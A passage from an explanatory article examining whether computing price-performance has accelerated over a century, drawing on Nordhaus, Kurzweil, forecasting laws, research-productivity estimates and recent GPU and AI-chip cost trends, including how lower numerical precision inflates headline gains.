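| Transistors | 1.4 years | 22,000 times | 590 to 820,000 times |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 1.5 years | 8,100 times | 25 to 2.6 million times |
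| Hard disks | 1.2 years | 110,000 times | 420 to 28 million times |

Transistors had the steadiest record of the three, with 38 years of data. The range still runs from halving every 2.2 years to halving every year, partly because technologies that improve quickly also tend to have larger shocks.

Under the same model, if computing were as volatile as transistor prices, its average rate could differ by about 30 percentage points from one decade to the next by chance alone. The accelerations of 1945 and 1985 in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* are larger than that, but the slowdown between them is not.

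Progress across the 53 technologies showed no general tendency to speed up. Acceleration would have made constant-rate forecasts too cautious, but the forecasts showed no significant bias for horizons up to 11 years, and beyond that progress was slightly slower than forecast. Using a longer history also improved the forecasts, as it should if the underlying rate is steady. These series are short, though. Farmer and Lafond note that the century-long studies of computing point to faster-than-exponential growth, and suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

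### Which simple rules forecast best?

Two years earlier, in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) had compared six published rules on 62 technologies, using 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each rule to the early years of a series and scored its predictions for the later years.

- Moore's law, in its general form, has cost falling by a fixed percentage every year.
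- Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, has cost falling by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles.
- A variant of Wright's law uses the total from one year earlier.
- Goddard's law depends on how much the industry makes in a year, which measures economies of scale.
- Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen combined total and yearly production.
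- Nordhaus combined total production with the passage of time.

Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worst over short periods. The rule that uses both kinds of production did worse over long periods, probably because its extra parameter let it fit noise.

Nordhaus's rule failed so badly that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the final comparison. It fitted the early years of each series well but gave large and erratic errors on the later ones. Every flexible curve carries this risk, including a double exponential, which was not among the six rules they tested. A close fit to twentieth-century machines therefore can't show that the curve will forecast progress in this century.

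Moore's and Wright's laws performed so similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If total production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts cost by 20 percent, cost falls by 20 percent every two years, and either law describes the result. Their predictions would differ if production began to double more quickly. Under Wright's law, cost would then fall faster, even if each doubling still cut it by only 20 percent.

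## What made improvement speed up?

Kurzweil explains the century of progress as a chain of S-curves, in which a new technology takes over whenever the old one approaches its limits. This could explain why progress continued, but not why it got faster. Nordhaus found two clear accelerations, around 1945 and 1985, and only the earlier one coincided with a change of technology.

### Did the old technologies stall first?

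Kurzweil's usual example is the vacuum tube. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he writes that transistors arrived when engineers could no longer shrink tubes and still keep a vacuum inside them. He adds that pressure to find a new technology grows as the current one's limits become apparent. In the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he made the same point and stressed that a transistor is a completely different device, not a small tube.

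The cost of computing with vacuum tubes could keep falling even after the tubes stopped shrinking. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* dates the machines of each type, so readers can compare its estimates of how fast costs fell before and after each change in technology. These estimates are logarithmic rates.

| New technology | First machine in the data | Fall in cost per year before | Fall in cost per year after |
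|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum tubes | 1942 | 0.6% (to 1945) | 45% (1945–1955) |
| Transistors | 1956 | 45% (1945–1955) | 43% (1955–1965) |
| Microprocessors | 1971 | 36% (1965–1975) | 22% (1975–1985) |

Mechanical calculators did stall before tubes arrived, but for 35 years, so any pressure their limits created for a replacement took a long time to have an effect. Relay computers fit the theory badly because tubes overtook them before they had much chance to approach a limit. They appear in Nordhaus's data only from 1939, three years before the first tube machine.

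Transistors replaced a technology that was still improving. Computing costs fell about as fast in the last full decade of tube computers as in the first decade of transistor computers. Kurzweil could reply that the tubes had stalled and that better memory and circuit design kept improving the computers. That is plausible, but it would mean design can keep price-performance rising even when the main component is near its limit.

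Progress slowed after the arrival of the microprocessor, which puts a whole processor on one chip. The slowdown may be partly due to the small personal computers that entered the data at that time. Progress then sped up in 1985, though no new technology was taking over. This also fits an S-curve, since a young technology should improve slowly before its fast phase. But if progress can speed up either when a technology arrives or fourteen years later, the theory is hard to test against a few dates.

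### Does a chain of S-curves accelerate?

If each technology improved price-performance a thousandfold over twenty years before the next replaced it, price-performance would double every two years on average, however many technologies there were. On a logarithmic chart, the line would be wavy but wouldn't bend upward overall. It would bend upward only if later technologies brought larger gains or ran their course more quickly.

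Kurzweil mostly separates what sustains exponential growth from what speeds it up. In the 2001 essay, a change of technology "enables exponential growth to continue", while growing resources produce the second exponential. But he also claims there that the time between such changes halves every decade, which would by itself make growth faster than exponential.

Computing has not followed that schedule. In Nordhaus's data, transistors arrived 14 years after tubes, and microprocessors 15 years after transistors. If the intervals had halved every decade, the second would have been about half as long as the first. Microprocessors have lasted 55 years. Computing could be an exception, since Kurzweil was describing technology in general, but it is also the main example.

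Other industries show that a new technology can speed up progress but doesn't have to. *The real cost of sequencing* (Muir, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that the cost of reading DNA roughly followed Moore's law until 2008, when a new generation of machines took over. The cost of a personal genome then fell from $340,000 in 2008 to $4,200 in 2015, halving about every 13 months. Hard drives went through five basic technologies in 25 years, which together kept storage density doubling at a steady rate of roughly once a year.

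S-curves also appear within one of Kurzweil's technologies. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, took the densest chip from Fairchild, and later Intel, for each year between 1959 and 2013. They counted transistors per square millimeter because chips had also been getting larger, and a larger chip can hold more transistors of the same size.

In a fit with two straight segments, density doubled every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months after that. A series of six S-curves, or waves of growth, fitted better, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. In a typical wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at least three. Burg and Ausubel tentatively link the waves to changes in manufacturing, such as the flat transistor of 1959, silicon gates in 1971 and the ultraviolet lasers that printed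 circuits in the 1990s.

The midpoints of the six waves are 1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008. The average gap between them was seven years up to 1980 and more than nine years after that. Since the waves brought broadly similar gains, the longer gaps mean that improvement along this chain of S-curves slowed down.

The waves may not all reflect technical limits. The data come from only two companies, and a plateau could mean that Intel had no reason to release a denser chip that year. Burg and Ausubel suggest that chipmakers kept selling established products to recover their research costs. Six S-curves also have 18 adjustable numbers, which is a lot for at most 55 yearly data points.

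### War or electronics?

Nordhaus's best estimate is that rapid progress began in 1944, so the Second World War is an obvious possible cause. Armies needed calculations for artillery and codebreaking, and governments paid for machines that no business would have ordered.

Demand can't be the whole explanation, because wartime customers also bought machines that were poor value. Calculating with the Harvard Mark I was barely cheaper than using a clerk, and the ENIAC was much cheaper to use because it was electronic. Production of calculating machines also boomed during the First World War, but Nordhaus found no comparable fall in the cost of calculation.

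Computing speeds rose sharply with the change to electronics. According to *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the median machine ran at 0.75 cycles per second in 1900–1939 and at 25,000 in the 1940s. The war may have determined when this jump happened and who paid for it without being the reason electronic machines were better.

For progress to stay fast for sixty years after the initial jump, electronics also had to be easier to keep improving. Shrinking an electronic component usually makes it faster and cheaper to produce in bulk. Gears and counters had much less room for this kind of improvement.

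Cold War spending may have helped to maintain the pace, but it doesn't explain the later changes well. Progress slowed between 1945 and 1985, during the Cold War, then sped up in 1985 and stayed fast in the decade after the Cold War ended. Military orders could have been essential to the early computer industry and still have had little to do with the later acceleration.

### Can mass production explain it?

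If manufacturers learn by making things, as Wright's law implies, a mass market should speed up progress, because total production doubles more often.

Adding machines provide an early test. Manufacturers had made about 8,200 calculating machines by 1900 and 910,000 by 1920, which is almost seven doublings. If each doubling cut costs by 20 percent, costs should have fallen by nearly 80 percent. In Nordhaus's data, the price of a machine relative to its speed fell by roughly that much, but the total cost of a calculation fell little because it included the operator's wages.

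The same rate of learning is far too slow to explain the fall in cost after 1985. To produce Nordhaus's 74 percent annual fall, total production would have had to grow about tenfold every year, or ten-billionfold in a decade, and computer sales never grew that fast.

Wright's law works better if production is counted in transistors rather than computers, because each computer contains more transistors every year. But much of the growth in transistor production comes from fitting more of them on a chip, which is part of the progress the law is supposed to explain. Lower prices also increase production, since cheaper computers sell in larger numbers. The law's good forecasting record doesn't settle whether growing production causes the progress or results from it.

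The mass market for personal computers is still a good candidate for the cause of the 1985 acceleration, but its effect must have been partly indirect. Between the 1980s and the 1990s, the median machine in Nordhaus's data became about 270 times faster, while the cost of a calculation fell about 2,300-fold. Cheaper machines therefore contributed a factor of only eight or nine. Most of the gain came from faster machines, and manufacturers could not increase speed just by making more of the same machine.

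Large sales could pay for the factories and research behind faster chips. Muir and colleagues cite Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. A company can afford such a factory only if it can spread the cost over many chips.

Competition may also have mattered. *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes the faster fall in chip prices that began in 1995 to intense competition, which cut the time between chip generations from three years to two. If each generation brings the same improvement, this raises the rate of progress by half. The article warns that the speedup might be temporary. Nordhaus's measure of computing power shows no acceleration in 1995, so this explanation fits chip prices better than it fits the century-long chart.

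### What if each advance makes the next one harder?

Kurzweil's model makes the growth rate of knowledge proportional to the resources that people devote to computing. Economists have tested almost the same assumption, using research effort in place of spending on computing. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) write it as:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

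If research productivity is constant, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth rate. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" tests this on Moore's law, using the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip equipment. It divides the total by the wages of college graduates to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

An earlier version of *Are ideas getting harder to find?* reports that the effective number of researchers working to improve chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. It assumes that chip density grew at a steady 35 percent a year over the same period, measured as a logarithmic rate. If research productivity had stayed constant, growth would have become 18 times faster, and density would have been doubling every 40 days by 2014. Instead, research productivity fell 18-fold. The version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020 also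 reports that the number of researchers rose more than 18-fold.

The size of the fall in research productivity depends on whose research counts. Other ways of adding up the industry's spending give a fall by a factor of 8 to 26. Missing some of the early spending would exaggerate the fall, so Bloom and colleagues included firms that are no longer well known. Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the 1971 total. Useful ideas from other fields would have the opposite effect, by making chip research look more productive than it was.

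Adding this difficulty to Kurzweil's equation changes the outcome. If β measures how quickly discoveries get harder, the equation becomes:

dW/dt = k·e^(ct)·W^(1−β)

Here W is knowledge, c is the growth rate of resources and k is a constant. Setting β to zero gives Kurzweil's version. The rest follows in four steps:

1. Dividing by W gives the growth rate of knowledge, g = k·e^(ct)·W^(−β). Growing resources raise it, while accumulated knowledge lowers it.
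2. The growth rate therefore changes by c − βg a year, as a proportion of itself.
3. While g is small, βg hardly matters, and g rises almost exponentially, as in Kurzweil's model.
4. When g reaches c/β, the two effects cancel. From then on, growth is an ordinary exponential at the rate c/β.

Bloom and colleagues estimate β at about 0.2 for Moore's law, because research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year while density grew by 35 percent. The made-up example below uses that value of β, with research effort growing by 6.8 percent a year and knowledge initially growing by 3.4 percent.

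| Year | Doubling time if β is 0.2 | Doubling time if β is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 years | 20 years |
| 25 | 5.4 years | 3.7 years |
| 50 | 2.7 years | 8 months |
| 75 | 2.2 years | 45 days |
| 100 | 2.1 years | 8 days |

Improvement can speed up despite diminishing returns. With β at 0.2, the doubling time falls by almost 90 percent in the first half of the century and then levels off at about two years. Someone who saw only the first fifty years could easily mistake this for a double exponential. But the acceleration continues forever only if β is exactly zero, and every estimate Bloom and colleagues give for Moore's law is above zero.

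Their estimates concern chip density, while Kurzweil's claim is about price-performance. A rough check with Nordhaus's figures gives a similar result. The cost of computing fell by 36 percent a year in 1965–1975 and by 61 percent a year in 1995–2006, so the annual rate of decline less than doubled. If research effort grew by 6.8 percent a year, it rose about elevenfold between 1971 and 2006.

### Steady progress from growing effort

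Even as research productivity falls, the growth rate can stay at c/β indefinitely, as long as research effort keeps growing at the rate c. If effort grew only half as fast, growth would eventually settle at half the rate. In the example above, the doubling time would lengthen from two years to four.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the study, objects to treating exponential growth as the normal outcome. Chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, an increase of some 32 million times. The comment finds it unsurprising that the next doubling should take 25 times as many researchers. Each of them adds more than a million times as many transistors per square millimeter as a researcher did in the early 1970s.

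This supports part of Kurzweil's argument. Existing technology evidently helps people build the next generation, almost in proportion to how good it already is. With β at 0.2, each doubling of density makes the next one only about 15 percent harder. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews evidence that improvements take more and more research in many other fields. Chips are among the mildest cases. Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.4 for the US economy as a whole and 4.5 or more for corn yields.

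Research productivity in chips has fallen quickly mainly because research effort has grown quickly. Bloom and colleagues think effort has grown because chips have so many uses that customers keep paying for better ones. Kurzweil gives a similar reason for the growth in resources.

Under the formula c/β, the rate of progress could also rise permanently if c rose or β fell. Faster growth in the computer industry's research would raise c, and a move to a technology that is easier to improve would lower β. In either case, progress would speed up for a while before settling at a higher rate. With research growing by 6.8 percent a year, reducing β from 3.4 to 0.2 would raise the long-run growth rate from 2 percent to 34 percent. Nobody has estimated β for adding machines, but a difference of this kind between gears and electronics would explain much of the speedup after 1945.

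### What could replace flat chips?

In 2001, Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. He expected the sixth technology to be three-dimensional computing, since chips are flat, unlike brains. His candidates included stacked silicon circuits and circuits made from carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms. He also listed computers based on light, crystals, DNA and quantum physics. In his reply to Lanier, he wrote that dozens of projects were already under way and several had produced small working systems.

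Twenty years later, Burg and Ausubel were still discussing candidates: finer methods of printing circuits, nanotransistors, single-atom transistors, and quantum computers. Finer printing would extend the existing technology, and quantum computers have an advantage only on certain problems. Intel had already begun using the third dimension in a small way, with transistors that stand up from the chip's surface. By Burg and Ausubel's analysis, these only allowed miniaturization to continue at a slowing rate.

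Another option is to make chips much larger. The company Cerebras built one with 1.2 trillion transistors and 56 times the area of the largest graphics chip of the time. A larger chip puts more computing in one place and speeds up communication between its parts, but it doesn't by itself make each transistor cheaper. Heat is also a problem, and some chips already have to keep parts of their circuitry switched off to avoid overheating.

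Burg and Ausubel also fitted one large S-curve to the midpoints of their six waves. The curve implies that density will level off after one or two more waves, but they call this projection speculative, and it rests on only six points. The ultimate physical limits are many orders of magnitude away, and Burg and Ausubel think the rising cost of research and manufacturing may matter just as much.

Kurzweil's theory doesn't give a deadline for the next technology, which makes it hard to refute. The clearest evidence against it would be a long period in which flat chips stopped improving and nothing replaced them. Something similar happened to mechanical calculators between 1907 and 1942.

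## How fast has price-performance improved since 2000?

Computing has kept getting cheaper since 2000, but estimates of how long price-performance takes to double range from just over a year to more than twenty years. Most of the difference comes from which kind of processor people measure and how many bits they use for each number. Improvement has slowed sharply for the general-purpose processors that run everyday software, while graphics chips and AI chips have kept improving, partly by switching to simpler arithmetic.

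### General processors

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* gives the fastest estimate, with instructions per second per dollar growing tenfold about every four years between 2000 and 2014, or doubling every 1.2 years.

In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) found much slower progress. They extended Nordhaus's record to 2022 using scores from the SPEC benchmarks, which run real programs, and chip prices from three websites. Some of the tests time a single task, while others count how many tasks a machine finishes when it runs many at once. Half the tests use whole numbers and half use floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation. The paper gives its rates as base-10 logarithms, which the next table converts to doubling times.

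| Test | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many whole-number tasks | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 5.9 years |
| One whole-number task | 2.7 years | 4.8 years | 12.5 years |
| Many floating-point tasks | 1.2 years | 2.9 years | 7.2 years |
| One floating-point task | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | cost rose |
| Average of the four | 1.5 years | 3.4 years | 21 years |

In the last period, the cost of a single floating-point task rose by about 15 percent a year, and the gain on a single whole-number task was too small to distinguish from zero. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI may have pushed up the price of chips that are good at floating-point work. Chip shortages after 2020 may have worsened the slowdown, though it began before them.

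The earlier slowdown has a physical cause. Until about 2004, transistors used proportionally less power as they shrank, which engineers call Dennard scaling, so chipmakers could fit twice as many in the same area without using more electricity. After that, higher speeds would have overheated the chips, so manufacturers put several processors, called cores, on each chip instead. Extra cores help a server with many jobs to do but do little for one job that has to run step by step, so the single-task rows are generally worse.

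Coyle and Hampton date the slowdown in computing as a whole to the mid-2010s, after accounting for graphics chips and cloud services. But by their own figures, general processors improved less than half as fast after 2005 as they had before, and including graphics chips barely changes that.

From 2000 to 2014, price-performance rose about 3,000-fold in AI Impacts' data, while even the best row of the table implies a gain of less than 200-fold. Counting instructions may explain some of the gap, because a processor that can issue more instructions per second doesn't always run real programs proportionally faster. The SPEC scores are also mostly for servers, while the instruction counts cover various kinds of computer.

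### Transistors and energy

The number of transistors on a chip is also growing more slowly. *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) plots the average for general processors in each year from 1975 to 2025 and finds that it is falling behind Moore's law.

The data come from the MIT Processor Database, which MIT launched at a supercomputing conference on November 17, 2026. According to *MIT processor database just released* (Koomey, 2026), the project began about five years earlier, when Jonathan Koomey and Zachary Schmidt compiled a set of processor records. Sony PlayStation funded that work because it wanted to show its engineers the recent trends. Koomey and Schmidt later worked with Neil Thompson's group at MIT. The public database covers general processors and graphics chips.

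Koomey's graph measures transistors, not price, and it tracks the average processor instead of each year's best value. But it does show that one of the main sources of cheaper computing has weakened.

Gains in energy efficiency have slowed as well. In 2010, Koomey and colleagues found that computations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years since the 1950s, a trend now known as Koomey's law. In 2016, Koomey and the chip engineer Samuel Naffziger found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000, which reduces the improvement over a decade from 83-fold to 14-fold.

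Energy efficiency and price-performance depend on some of the same things. When smaller transistors stopped saving as much power, chips could no longer run much faster without overheating, so buyers got less extra speed for their money. The two measures can still move separately, because an efficient chip can be expensive.

### Graphics chips

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, applies the same instruction to many numbers at once. Companies first built GPUs to draw images for video games. The design also suits neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, because they mostly multiply large tables of numbers.

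AI Impacts' *Recent Trend in the Cost of Computing* (2017), the first careful study of GPU prices, suggested that improvement in price-performance had slowed. It focused on GPUs because they had become the cheapest source of calculations. Using manufacturers' peak speeds for 32-bit calculations, it found that the best price-performance was rising tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or doubling every 3 to 5 years. A separate set of benchmark scores gave a doubling time of 3.7 years. Grace (2017) announced the result with warnings about badly matched measures and possible undiscovered errors.

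In 2022, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, from the research group Epoch AI, combined two collections into a larger dataset of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Again using 32-bit calculations, it found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. The GPUs that AI researchers used improved faster, doubling every 2.07 years, but Epoch suspected this was partly because researchers had started buying better GPUs. The best-value GPU of each month, the series closest to a Kurzweil-style chart, improved more slowly, doubling every 2.95 years.

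Two later studies found about the same 32-bit rate. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected the specifications of 102 GPUs that Nvidia sold for data centers between 2007 and 2025. Performance per dollar grew by 31 percent a year, doubling every 2.5 years. They also cite Baily and colleagues, who found that the cost of GPU computing fell by about 24 percent a year, which gives the same doubling time. The studies share some of their price data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

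The peak 32-bit speed of Nvidia's chips doubled every 1.67 years, but their price-performance improved considerably more slowly because release prices rose by about 15 percent a year. Memory capacity per dollar grew by only 9 percent a year and the rate at which memory delivers data by 8 percent, so each took eight or nine years to double. A chip cannot reach its peak speed when data arrives too slowly, so the price of useful work may have fallen more slowly than these figures suggest.

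It isn't clear that GPUs have improved at a steady rate. Coyle and Hampton split Epoch's 470 GPUs at 2015 and found a doubling time of 2.1 years before that date and 3.7 years after it. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted a single rate to the whole period, so their estimate cannot show whether progress slowed. They also included Nvidia's tensor cores, which Epoch had analyzed separately and which are circuits dedicated to multiplying tables of numbers. The cores began to handle 32-bit data in 2020 and gave the later chips a large boost.

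### AI chips

Jurvetson's updates of Kurzweil's chart show the same change in hardware. In *Moore's Law over 120 Years* (2016), the seven newest points are all Nvidia GPUs, following thirty years of general-purpose processors. In *Moore's Law over 125 years*, the frontier has moved to Dojo, a chip Tesla designed for its own neural networks. Because Tesla built Dojo for its own use, its price is an estimated cost, much like that of the Harvard Mark I.

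In the 2024 chart on steve.blog, Jurvetson treats Nvidia's Hopper chips as a transitional type between GPUs and specialized AI chips, because Nvidia optimized them for 8-bit calculations. The final dot is a 2026 forecast for an analog chip from Mythic. It shows the estimated price-performance if Mythic moved an existing design from a very old manufacturing process to a newer one.

For the most recent series, Epoch AI estimated the sales and prices of 24 AI chips in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, then divided the total computing power sold by the total amount spent. In constant dollars, performance per dollar rose by 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. The record covers only twelve quarters, and the 90 percent confidence interval for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years.

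The growth was very uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's new Blackwell generation came to account for most spending. Estimates of the growth rate therefore depend heavily on their start and end dates. Epoch's longer comparison gives a steadier measure. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which also works out to a doubling every 1.7 years.

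The next table puts the main estimates side by side.

| Source | Period | Hardware | Measure of performance | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2000–2014 | Various computers | Instructions per second | 1.2 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | 2000–2005 | General processors | Real programs | 1.5 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | 2005–2015 | General processors | Real programs | 3.4 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | 2015–2022 | General processors | Real programs | 21 years |
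| AI Impacts | Decade to 2017 | Best-value GPUs | 32-bit, peak | 3–5 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 2006–2021 | 470 GPUs | 32-bit, peak | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | Nvidia data-center GPUs | 32-bit, peak | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | Nvidia data-center GPUs | 16-bit, peak | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, latest | 2023–2025 | AI chips sold | Operations × bits, peak | 1.7 years |

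The recent doubling times get shorter further down the table, but this is not evidence of acceleration. The measure changes too.

### How much does the change of processor add?

At Coyle and Hampton's rates, a dollar bought about 70 times as much computing on GPUs in 2022 as in 2006, and about 8 times as much on general processors. A chart that switched from general processors to GPUs would therefore show about nine times as much improvement as one that stayed with general processors, or about three extra doublings.

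The GPUs' true advantage may be smaller, because their figures are peak speeds while those for general processors come from real programs. The general-processor average also includes single-task tests, which GPUs are not built for. On the integer test with many tasks, general processors gained about 22-fold, which reduces the GPUs' advantage to a factor of about three.

The result for computing as a whole depends on the share done on GPUs. Coyle and Hampton had no data on this share, so they tried several assumptions. If GPUs made up 5 percent of computing by the end of the period, the doubling time for 2015–2022 was 16 years. If they made up half, it was less than four years. With weights based on the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, it was about five years. A payroll department and an AI company could therefore have seen very different rates of progress in those years.

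Energy efficiency follows a similar pattern. For the best Nvidia GPU of each year, 16-bit operations per watt doubled every 1.57 years between 2007 and 2025, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. This matches the rate of Koomey's law before 2000, but part of the gain comes from using numbers with fewer bits.

### One chip at five levels of precision

Numerical precision is the number of bits a computer uses for each number. A 32-bit number can take about 4.3 billion different values, a 16-bit number about 65,000, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so the same chip can process more of them at once. Del Sozzo and colleagues give a rule of thumb that halving the number of bits doubles the speed.

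Nvidia's B300, from 2025, shows the effect. It is specified at 4,500 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 14,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers. The other rows follow from the rule, except that 64-bit calculations are at least 16 times slower than 32-bit ones. The last column is the number of operations times the number of bits.

| Bits per number | Trillion operations per second | Doublings compared with 32 bits | Trillion bit-operations per second |
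|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 70 at most | −4 or lower | 4,500 at most |
| 32 | 1,125 | 0 | 36,000 |
| 16 | 2,250 | 1 | 36,000 |
| 8 | 4,500 | 2 | 36,000 |
| 4 | 14,000 | 3.6 | 56,000 |

The chip costs the same whichever number format its buyer uses, so moving from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers raises its operations per dollar by 3.6 doublings with no change in the hardware. At the 32-bit rate of progress, a gain that large takes about nine years.

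Switching to lower-precision arithmetic partway through a chart is enough to change its trend. If 32-bit price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, it doubles about seven times between 2007 and 2025. A chart that compared the 2007 chip's performance on 32-bit work with the 2025 chip's on 4-bit work would show nearly eleven doublings, one every 1.7 years. Nvidia's GPUs have supported 16-bit arithmetic in hardware only since 2016 and 4-bit arithmetic since 2024, so the extra doublings would all come near the end, and the line would bend upward even if the chips were improving at a constant rate.

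The 16-bit row in the table of estimates has a milder version of this problem. Nvidia's GPUs from before 2016 had no 16-bit circuits, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use the GPUs' 32-bit speeds instead. The 16-bit series therefore starts at the same level as the 32-bit series and ends higher. Over 18 years, the difference between the two growth rates compounds to a factor of about 3.5.

*Huang's law*, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, shows how much such changes can add to a headline figure. In a 2024 version, the speed of Nvidia's chips rises a thousandfold in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200, or ten doublings. About two of those doublings come from measuring the P100 with 16-bit numbers and the B200 with 4-bit numbers. Another comes from counting a shortcut called sparsity, which lets the chip skip calculations when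 at least half the numbers are zero. A fourth comes from joining two pieces of silicon and selling them as one chip. The remaining six doublings are still an impressive gain in speed, but price-performance improved by less because the price of the chips also rose.

One way to keep precision from distorting a trend is to use the same number of bits throughout. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) does this by showing Epoch's GPU data at 32 bits, but this leaves out the faster modes that AI developers now use.

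The other is to multiply operations by bits, as in the last column above. Epoch's latest series does this, much like the Roberts measure that Gray used. A chip then gets the same score for 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit work. But the B300 still scores about 1.6 times as high at 4 bits, so the measure doesn't remove the effect completely. It may also overrate work on short numbers in general. Multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers by splitting them into 4-bit pieces takes 64 small multiplications, but the measure gives eight of these the same score as one 32-bit multiplication.

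### List price, street price and rent

Nvidia doesn't usually announce a retail price for its best data-center chips. Large customers negotiate their own deals, often for complete systems. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the release price of such a chip as more theoretical than official, and they had to leave about a third of their GPUs out of the price analysis. They also didn't adjust prices for inflation. In Epoch's latest series, that adjustment raises annual growth modestly, from 45 to 49 percent.

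Epoch AI estimates street prices, which are what buyers actually pay, from reported deals, executives' statements and the value of orders. It puts Nvidia's H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. After adjusting for inflation, the chip's price-performance thus improved by about 25 percent in two years, even though the chip got no faster. A series based only on launch prices would not capture this improvement. Another Epoch dataset assumes $25,000 for the first H100s in 2022, which gives some idea of how uncertain even recent prices are.

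Google and Amazon have mainly built AI chips for their own data centers, so some chips have no street price, and Epoch AI instead uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e gives about two and a half times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but an outside customer would probably have to pay more than Google does. Putting the TPU v6e at the frontier of a century-long chart would add 1.3 doublings over the GB300, some of them only because Nvidia's price includes its profit.

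The price of renting computing power covers buildings, staff and electricity as well as chips, and it can fall because of competition even when chips don't improve. In 2015, renting from a cloud provider cost around a hundred times as much as buying the cheapest hardware, according to AI Impacts. The price of one type of Amazon machine, on a three-year contract paid in advance, then fell from $1.17 an hour in April 2015 to 62 cents in October 2017. Coyle and Hampton found that British cloud prices fell fastest around the end of 2013, when a new competitor entered the market.

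Utilization matters even more. Nordhaus's method assumes 2,000 hours of use a year, which would put the cost of a $26,000 H100 at $2.60 an hour. A data center that kept it busy all year would pay 59 cents an hour, a difference equal to about two doublings of price-performance. Electricity adds little by comparison. An H100 that drew its full 700 watts all year would use about $610 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

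These series mostly exclude the rises in memory and accelerator prices during 2025 and 2026. Epoch's data end with the last quarter of 2025 because its later sales estimates are incomplete. Epoch also uses a single price for each chip except the H100 and the closely related H200, so its series would miss a price increase for any other chip already on sale. Series based on release prices would miss such increases too. At Epoch's latest rate of progress, a 20 percent rise in chip prices would cancel about five months of improvement, and a 50 percent rise would cancel about a year. Higher memory prices would also make complete systems more expensive, since they include far more than the processor. A temporary shortage would cause a temporary dip in price-performance, but only a lasting price increase would change the long-run rate.

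### Is it still the same calculation?

The argument for counting low-precision operations is that they do the work people now want done. A neural network adds up a very large number of small products, and it can often tolerate rough values for each one. If a 4-bit model gives answers as good as a 16-bit model's, the buyer has saved money just as surely as if transistors had become cheaper. A reader of the 2017 AI Impacts page put this simply, asking why a company shouldn't report speeds for a number format that works for machine learning. (The chip that prompted the question turned out to use 32-bit numbers after all.)

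Nvidia's engineers also see this as ordinary technical progress. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Reaffirms Huang's Law* reports a talk in which Bill Dally described a thousandfold gain in ten years in how fast one GPU runs AI models. Dally contrasted this with the progress of the previous generation of engineers, who could rely on transistors getting smaller and faster. New number formats took ingenuity, but earlier gains in the century-long chart also came from clever design.

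The objection is that a chart of calculations per dollar must use the same calculation throughout. Nordhaus's clerk added five-digit numbers, which need 17 bits each, so a 4-bit operation cannot add them. Even if a chip handled 4-bit whole numbers, it would have to split each of the clerk's numbers into five pieces, and multiplying two such numbers would take 25 operations. Simulations of the weather or of airflow around a wing often need 64 bits.

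For that engineer, the new chips can be worse than the old ones. The 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best GPUs peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has since fallen, while prices have gone up. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that 64-bit circuits take up space that could go to the circuits AI uses. Giving up 64-bit speed was Nvidia's choice, as AMD released a rival chip in 2025 that is more than sixty times as fast as the B300 on 64-bit work. Buyers of scientific computing can go to AMD, but a chart of Nvidia's AI performance would not show the decline in 64-bit speed.

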